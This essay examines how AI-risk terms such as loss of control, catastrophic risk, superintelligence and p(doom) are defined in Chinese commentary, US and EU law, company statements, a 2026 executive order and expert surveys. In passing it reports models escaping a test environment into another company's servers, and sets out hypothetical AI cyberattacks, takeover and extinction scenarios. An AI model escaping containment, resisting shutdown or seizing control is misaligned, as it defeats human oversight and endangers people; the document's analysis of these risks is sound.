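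The everyday word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", covers very different degrees of trouble. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, called this *shikong* (Zhong 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, "Who takes the blame if AI loses control?"). Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will escape human control completely, and the commentary used the same word for that outcome, adding only *wanquan* (完全), "completely". It called the worst outcome *shengcun weixie* (生存威胁), "threat to survival".

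The journal itself took up the subject in November, in an essay under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), put several of the terms into one sentence:

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Nearest English term |
|---|---|---|
| 前沿模型 | Front-line models | Frontier models |
| 脱离人类约束 | Break away from human restraint | Loss of control |
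| 智能爆发 | Outburst of intelligence | Intelligence explosion |
| 与人类预期不一致的目标 | Goals inconsistent with human expectations | Misaligned goals |
| 威胁人类生存的重大安全风险 | Major safety or security risk that threatens human survival | Extinction risk |

According to the sentence, frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human restraint, AI could develop goals that people did not expect during an intelligence explosion, and a major risk to human survival might even appear. The first claim is about the present, and the other two are hedged. The sentence's word for "explosion" is *baofa* (爆发), which is also used for volcanic eruptions and epidemics. A more literal translation of Good's "explosion" would be *baozha* (爆炸), which is used for bombs.

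"Human survival" is narrower than "humanity's potential". Chinese writers often translate "existential risk" as *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), or "survival risk". A reader who knew only this translation would have no reason to think the term covered a future in which people survive but have no power. In that respect, the Chinese term is closer to the definition in the American act of 2022 than to Bostrom's.

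*人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract published on Qiushi's website eleven days later, kept the sentence word for word, so the wording was probably deliberate. But it is one sentence in a long essay that gives more space to poor countries' lack of computing power and to rivalry between states. The same essay opposes stretching the concept of "national security" in AI, and there *anquan* refers to something that, in the essay's view, other governments invoke too often.

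*为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, calls superintelligence *chaoji rengong zhineng* (超级人工智能), literally "super artificial intelligence". China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) translates this as "superintelligence", although the Chinese term excludes biological superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says the long-term challenge is to make it *duiqi* (对齐, "aligned") with human expectations, a word also used for lining up text on a page. Zeng ends by warning against leading society into a state that is *wanjie bufu* (万劫不复), an old Buddhist idiom meaning "not restored in ten thousand aeons". The idiom expresses the permanence in Bostrom's definition better than any of the official terms do.

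### Four scenarios

The differences are easier to see with examples. Suppose that

- an AI agent, with nobody supervising it, attacks power stations and ruins $2 billion worth of equipment before its operator shuts it down the next day
- terrorists make a virus with expert help from a frontier model, and the pandemic kills 12 million people before the world recovers
- AI systems take over the running of governments and the economy, and people can never remove them, but few people die
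- AI systems that nobody can switch off release an engineered pathogen that kills everyone

| Does the term cover it? | $2 billion cyberattack | 12 million deaths | Permanent loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | Yes | Yes | Only if one incident passes the threshold | Yes |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Yes, if the EU is badly affected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
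| Loss of control (International AI Safety Report) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss-of-control scenario (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm (Bletchley) | Unclear | Surely | Unclear | Surely |
| Threat to human survival (Qing Yuan) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Global catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Depends on how people fare | Yes |
| Existential risk | No | No | Yes | Yes |
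| Extinction risk | No | No | No | Yes |

Every term covers extinction, at least when it happens quickly. If people died out slowly because machines had taken the resources they lived on, there might be no "single incident", so the California definition might not apply. The terms differ most in how well they cover a takeover without mass death, and the American statutes cover it worst.

There are good reasons for a low threshold. Investigators can count 51 casualties, and a court can decide whether a model contributed to them. If the threshold were extinction, the law could not be enforced afterwards, and beforehand a company could always argue that no one had shown the risk to be "foreseeable". Smaller disasters may also happen often enough for people to learn from them. A low threshold also covers larger harms of the same kind, since a model that can help someone make a weapon that kills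 60 people may be able to help make one that kills millions. Legislators who consider extinction science fiction can still vote for such a law.

The objection is that one word then covers harms of very different sizes. The pandemic in the example kills over 200,000 times as many people as the smallest fatal incident above California's threshold. The single-incident requirement also produces odd results. A thousand incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 40,000 deaths, but none would count as catastrophic.

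I think the low threshold is right for triggering legal duties, but the name is less well chosen. New York's original term, "critical harm", could have worked as well without suggesting the collapse of civilisation. Raising the threshold wouldn't make the definition cover an AI takeover either, because the definition is based on deaths and property damage, and a takeover might involve little of either. The EU's code covers that case by naming loss of control directly, but this leaves companies and regulators to argue about when it has occurred.

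The blurring also matters more when the reported risk is high. If a company shows that its model poses almost no catastrophic risk in California's sense, the chance of the model killing everyone in one of the ways the law lists must be at least as small. But if the company reports a substantial catastrophic risk, readers can't tell from the term whether it means a wrecked substation or human extinction.

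## What happened when companies and the US government adopted "superintelligence"?

Several large companies had made superintelligence a product goal by the time members of Congress proposed to ban it. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book. In June 2025 he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company".

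### From warning to product

OpenAI's first posts about superintelligence treated it as something to prepare for. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described it as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. They wanted an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to audit any project above a certain capability level. They argued against trying to stop superintelligence, because that would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

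A definition based on AGI is only as clear as the term "AGI". The comparison with a company is more concrete, but it measures output, and many copies of a competent but not brilliant system might together produce as much as a large company.

In July 2023 Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In the announcement, Sutskever and Leike warned that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or extinction. They wrote in a footnote that they chose the term "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. Both men left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

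A month later Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. In their launch statement, they declared superintelligence "within reach" and promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They did not define superintelligence there, but Sutskever told Bloomberg that by "safe" he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the internet industry's name for moderating content. By April 2025 investors reportedly valued the company at $32 billion, though it had no product on sale.

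Meta adopted the word in the summer of 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Gross, among others. In his open letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that the technology would help its users reach their goals and be better friends, perhaps through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasted this with companies that, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. The letter doesn't define superintelligence, but on a call with investors the same day he defined it as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way".

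That is a stricter test than Bostrom's, which requires a large margin but allows a few exceptions. The product doesn't seem to require AI anywhere near that capable, since glasses that reminded people of their friends' birthdays would already make some of them better friends.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), by contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, described very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted systems with limited autonomy that tend to specialise in one domain, and dismissed the alternative as "ill-defined and ethereal". One of his main examples was "medical superintelligence". A few months earlier, Microsoft had reported that its diagnostic system solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors working without books or colleagues solved 20 percent.

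A program that outdoes every doctor at diagnosis and does little else resembles the chess programs that Bostrom deliberately excluded from his definition of superintelligence. Suleyman's systems might well be safer than a general superintelligence, and he chose them partly for that reason. But a reader who knew the word from Bostrom would expect Microsoft to be building a general superintelligence, which Suleyman said it wasn't.

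"Safe", "personal" and "humanist" describe promised outcomes and don't help anyone decide whether a given machine is a superintelligence.

### The call for a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, between Zuckerberg's letter and Suleyman's, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

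The definition is in the preamble, which describes many leading companies as aiming to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's 2014 definition, except that he wrote "humans" rather than "all humans".

The statement therefore opposes only the most ambitious kind of AI that companies call superintelligence. The ban would allow Microsoft to build its diagnostic system and Meta to sell its glasses, as long as the AI behind the glasses didn't meet the definition that Zuckerberg gave investors.

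Some executives have since returned to warning about superintelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, which still has "superintelligence" in the name of its laboratory. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

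### What the order requires

On September 22, 2026, the day he addressed the United Nations General Assembly, Donald Trump announced "super intelligence" as the federal government's new name for AI (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). A week later he signed Executive Order 14434 (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Hours before signing it, he hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch to discuss the risks of AI (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

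Technology executives also signed a separate accord, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump posted two pages online under the order's title. The signatures on them include those of Trump, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). An executive order needs only the president's signature, so the executives' signatures probably belong to the accord.

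The law firm Wiley summarises the order in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (October 2026). Executive departments and agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", to the "maximum extent permitted by law". This applies to

- official correspondence and public communications
- websites
- reports and policy documents
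- other materials that are not statutes

Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and agency documents keep their wording unless someone amends them. A president cannot rewrite a statute by executive order. For example, federal law establishes a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which will keep that name until Congress changes it. An official writing to the committee about its subject may therefore have to use both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" in one sentence.

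The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That section, as reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The definition sets no minimum level of ability and doesn't compare the machine with people.

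This arrangement may be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of SI, including possible changes to the statute's definition of AI. Giella's article, which Newsweek published eight days after the deadline, still gives the September definition and mentions no proposal from Kratsios. He may have delivered one privately, but agencies were still working with a definition that covers all AI.

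Wiley looks for hints of the eventual definition in a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on September 23. Kratsios spoke about economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation. None of this indicates how capable a system would have to be to count as SI.

### The administration's reasons

Trump objects to the word "artificial", which he told the General Assembly made the technology sound fake. He made the case again on December 4, saying "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful.

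The order argues that today's technology far exceeds what people envisioned when "artificial intelligence" came into use, and that frontier systems go well beyond copying or automating particular human abilities. It also says these systems make people more inventive in science, medicine and nearly everything else. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accompanied the order, and Stanciuc reports that it criticizes the old name for implying tools that merely copy human thinking.

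This has some merit. "Artificial" can mean either "made by people" or "fake", as in "artificial flowers". The computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and the proposal described making machines "simulate" intelligence. But a system that proves theorems nobody had proved before is doing more than copying.

But the definition covers every system, not just the frontier systems the argument is about. If the administration wanted a grander name for only the most capable models, it could have limited "SI" to them or used "frontier AI", which governments had agreed on at Bletchley three years earlier.

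Trump also polled his followers on Truth Social. Stanciuc reports that they could choose "super intelligence" or "superior intelligence", but not the old name, and that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence".

### The critics' reasons

Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that Trump's new name for AI was already a term of art with a different meaning. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports a separate objection from some experts, who consider the name more aspirational than accurate. Someone who thinks the best models of late 2026 are close to superintelligence could reject the second objection and still agree with the first, since the order gives those models the same name as a program that reads postcodes.

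Guy Zidkia, who heads a company called mylo AI, supports the term "superintelligence" and told Newsweek that adopting it recognises how the technology is evolving. But his own definition, intelligence that surpasses "the best human minds across virtually every field", describes almost none of the systems that the order covers.

Others see a political motive. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Those calls included a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it can't explain the name, because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed it a day after Trump announced the name, before he signed the order. Trump may have wanted to take a frightening word away from the people campaigning against superintelligence,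 but his stated reasons, which are about making AI sound better, explain the choice well enough.

### Who uses the new name

California was the first to refuse the new term. Governor Gavin Newsom signed his own order on September 30, the day after Trump signed his, according to WORLD's *Dueling Trump, Newsom executive orders spar over tech terminology* (2026). Order N-10-26 keeps "artificial intelligence" in use at all state agencies, "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". A company that sells the same software to both governments may therefore have to call it AI in state bids and SI in federal ones. Wiley warns of similar mismatches with international standards and with companies' own compliance programmes.

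Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed in a post on December 1 that from 2027 Congress would also refuse to use "SI" for artificial intelligence, except for a frontier language model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super ...". His exception would restore something like the research meaning. But he wrote the term as two words, as the White House does, so spelling alone won't show which meaning a writer intends.

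Federal agencies have mostly complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was working to update its communications to include the new term. The home page of a government website, SI.gov, is titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* and applies the term to initiatives that predate it. The Genesis Mission, a programme from November 2025 for using AI in science, is now called an "SI-for-Science initiative", and a July 2025 order on exporting American AI technology is listed as "The American SI Stack". The page could give readers the impression that the United States had a superintelligence programme in 2025.

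On October 8 Trump declared that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY", but his own White House had not stopped using the term, according to an Axios report relayed in Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). The fact sheet's web page has menu links to "Lead the World in AI" and AI.gov.

Giella found the same mix of terms elsewhere in December. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain, a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS).

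New organisations have had less trouble, since they have no old name to replace. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An AI researcher could easily take the name to mean that the group is preparing specifically for the arrival of superintelligence.

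### Why a spam filter is Super Intelligence

Under the order, an ordinary spam filter has counted as Super Intelligence since September 29, because it meets the statutory definition that the order relies on. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It learns from messages that users have marked as junk and uses this to predict whether a new message is junk. Then it decides which folder the message goes in, which influences a virtual environment.

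The table compares this with the other definitions, using a second program that diagnoses illness better than any doctor but can do nothing else.

| Source of the definition | What counts as superintelligence | Superhuman diagnostic program | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | AI dramatically more capable than AGI | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence Inc., 2024 | Not defined | Unclear | Surely not |
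| Meta, 2025 | AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way | No | No |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Very advanced AI that serves people and tends to specialise | Yes | No |
| Call for a prohibition, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No |
| Executive Order 14434, 2026 | Everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes |

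The federal term also covers superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, at least when it is an AI system, because a machine that far outdid people at nearly everything could presumably also do narrow tasks such as filtering spam. But the term puts that machine in the same category as millions of harmless programs.

In the first week of December, Sanders again said that the government should ban superintelligence. As researchers use the word, a ban would stop companies from building machines that greatly exceed people in nearly all domains. Under the order's definition, it would outlaw spam filters and the software that banks use to spot stolen cards. Hardly anyone wants that, so an opponent could make the proposal look absurd by using the federal definition.

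If the Sanders and Casar bill became law, a court would not read it this way, because the bill has its own definition and an executive order cannot override a statute. Confusion is more likely where nobody defines the term, as in speeches, headlines and letters. If a senator asked the Energy Department whether it was funding work on superintelligence, a scientist there might say no, meaning that no project aimed to build a machine that outdoes people at nearly everything. An official who followed the order would have to say yes and could list 12 new projects.

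Researchers can also misread the government's slogans. On SI.gov, the government announces that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. The initiatives on the page are mostly about science programmes, permits for data centres, exports and a competition for schoolchildren, but a researcher who worries about loss of control would take the announcement as a plan to be the first to build the most dangerous machine in history.

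## Does the wording of a question change estimates of the risk?

The people who write a survey and the people who answer it can mean different things by "superintelligence". Researchers have tested how much this matters by asking about nearly the same event in different words. Some changes of wording made no difference, while others moved the answers by decades or by a factor of several hundred thousand.

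### Tasks and occupations

The best-known example comes from an AI Impacts survey in autumn 2023, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when machines could beat human workers at every *task*, or "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and 774 estimated when machines could do so in every *occupation*, or "full automation of labor".

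| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

The researchers put full automation 69 years after HLMI, though it should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task an accountant does, they can do the accountant's job. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives an average wait of 122 years for full automation.

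Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. "Occupation" may also make people think of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions said to consider only what was feasible. And before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common choice. This last explanation seems the most promising, since someone who has just thought of a very hard case will probably choose a date late enough to include it, whereas "every task" doesn't bring any particular task to mind.

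The wording of a question can change the estimated date of HLMI even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The estimated time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years with the first wording and 34 years with the second.

Small changes to the threshold in a question can also change the answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences. The median respondent gave even odds of AI being able to automate 90 percent of human tasks within 25 years, and 99 percent within 50.

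All these forecasts are out of date. In 2023, researchers thought AI would need about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and it took three. But the gaps between answers to similar questions are still good evidence of how wording affects estimates.

### Three questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

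| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first. If terrorists used AI to make a virus that killed everyone, AI advances would have caused extinction, but nobody would have lost control of an AI. The second event therefore can't be more likely than the first, yet its median estimate is twice as high. This is probably because the second question includes a mechanism, and people tend to find an outcome more believable when they can picture how it would happen.

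The medians exaggerate the effect of wording. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can easily jump from 5 to 10 percent. The mean rose by only about a fifth. A similar difference appeared in 2022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding a hundred-year limit to the question made little difference, perhaps because most respondents were already thinking about this century.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a more general question, in which they assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100 percent among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 9 percent to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That is well below 16.2 percent, although the category sounds broader and the question assumed very capable machines. Respondents may have given a lower figure because they also had to assign probabilities to the good outcomes.

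People often argue about whether "safety" should cover bias. Some respondents read a definition of "AI safety research" whose examples included reducing bias in AI models, and others read the same definition without that example. The difference had no detectable effect on support for giving the research higher priority, which was 70 percent overall.

An open question can give a very different impression. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, few of whom named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can worry mostly about misinformation and still give extinction a 5 percent chance.

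### Catastrophe or extinction?

The AI Impacts questions combined extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent estimate applied to each. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, at least separated extinction from lesser catastrophes. Its 169 participants were experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left.

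| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A journalist could truthfully report that AI experts put the chance of disaster at 12 percent or at 3 percent, depending on which question the journalist cited. The superforecasters' two figures differ even more in relative terms. They also more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

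Wording can't explain why the experts and superforecasters gave different estimates, since both groups answered the same questions. The experts' estimate was nearly six times as high for catastrophe and nearly eight times as high for extinction. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. After four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

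The same project produced the most extreme wording effect. When college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey, they first saw examples of other probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Either way, most of these people probably had no settled estimate beforehand.

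Newer forecasts show how much depends on the conditions and the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from May and June 2026. These are the median experts' estimates that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
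| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts also gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That death toll is close to the threshold for "catastrophic risk" in California and New York law. So "experts expect an AI catastrophe by 2050" is arguably true if "catastrophe" is used as it is in those laws, but false if it means an event that kills hundreds of millions of people.

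The first version of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on this panel's early results, wrongly presented some answers as plain probabilities. The question had asked panellists to predict how others would later judge AI progress. Someone who is sure that a scenario will come true might still expect only 60 percent of the panel to agree. The institute corrected the report after a reader pointed out the error.

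### Do experts know the terms?

Survey writers can't assume that AI experts know the specialist vocabulary. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts how well they knew several terms. Most were academic researchers, and about 9 percent worked on AI safety.

| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
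| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

"Coherent extrapolated volition" is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like self-preservation whatever the final goal, is a much more widely used term. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent of respondents had *heard* of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this was the share who knew the term at least fairly well.

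People who knew the terms tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with one answer accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

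The link between knowing the terms and worrying about AI is also only a correlation. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs and are much more worried than the other groups, so including them would produce some correlation even if learning a term never changed anyone's mind. To test the effect of reading, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four passages, three warnings about technology or AI and one ordinary news article, and found no clear difference in their effects. But a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field. The sample was also small, since only about 10 percent of those invited replied, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

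Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" reasonably well, but 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Many therefore accepted the idea without knowing its name, and a survey that used the term without explaining it would have missed much of this agreement.

### What the public thinks

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of the American public with differently worded questions. All five used random samples, and in each one more people were negative about AI than positive.

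The gap between negative and positive answers depended on the options offered. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. Another 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited. In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, without a middle option, and 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent more good. The negative shares were almost the same in both polls, but the positive share was nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. Many people who lean towards optimism may choose a middle answer when one is offered.

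Pew also changed its terminology. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition, and concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. In 2026 it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" and the ratio was more than five to one. Pew treats the results as one trend. Most of the change is probably real, given how much happened in those five years, but the new wording may have contributed. Pew would have to randomly assign respondents in the same survey to one of the two versions to measure the effect of the wording.

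These questions concern AI in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September 30, has the most direct recent question about survival. It found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The combined 73 percent measures worry about a possibility, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned.

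*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports a 2023 poll in which Americans' median estimate of the likelihood of extinction from AI was 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. Newspapers could have reported either number as what "the typical American" thought.

Forcing people to choose between two risks also changes the results. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Many of them presumably worry about human misuse even more, so the 33 percent doesn't measure how many worry about autonomous AI at all.

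### Why p(doom) figures can't be compared

The term p(doom) reached people who had never heard of it in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called the researchers' odds "chilling" if taken at face value. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists some of them, ranging from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent to Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. Hinton told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess".

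The figures are hard to compare because the people who give them have different outcomes and periods in mind. Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is for a catastrophic outcome, and the Axios list gives no date for that outcome. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is for AI killing everyone within ten years. Hubinger's figure could easily reflect a gloomier view, even though it may look lower, because it is for a worse event and a shorter period.

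The conditions stated in a question also matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event in March 2026 that asked about extinction or severe disempowerment "resulting from unimpeded AI development". The median answer among 89 participants was 50 percent before the event and 70 percent afterwards. These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their concern is unsurprising. But even someone who is optimistic because they expect governments to step in might give a high answer, since the question is about unimpeded development.

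Suppose that Ana and Ben have exactly the same beliefs:

- There is a 25 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, and a 50 percent chance by 2100.
- If someone does, there is a 20 percent chance that humanity permanently loses control soon afterwards.
- If humanity loses control, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies soon afterwards.
- AI won't cause either outcome in any other way.

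Suppose Ana and Ben both see a 50 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100, a 20 percent chance that humanity permanently loses control if that happens, and a 50 percent chance that AI then kills everyone by 2100. Ana takes p(doom) to mean the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, so she multiplies 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 and reports 5 percent. Ben takes it to mean the chance that humanity permanently loses control if someone builds superintelligence, whether or not people survive, so he reports 20 percent. A newspaper might describe Ben as four times as worried as Ana, although they disagree only about what "p(doom)" means.

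| What "doom" means | By 2050 | By 2100 | If someone builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Humanity permanently loses control, with or without survivors | 5% | 10% | 20% |

People can also report the same number for different reasons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats p(doom) as the product of four conditional probabilities, and many combinations give the same result. One person might be sure that superintelligence is coming and think it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Another might think superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of ever being built and be sure that it would kill everyone. Both have a p(doom) of 10 percent, but evidence that superintelligence was close would barely affect the first person's estimate and would greatly raise the second's.

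The same paper puts both Paul Christiano and Hinton at about 50 percent. Christiano's figure presumably reflects the broadest of the estimates he published in 2023, not his much lower one for an AI takeover. Hinton's figure is far above the range in Axios.

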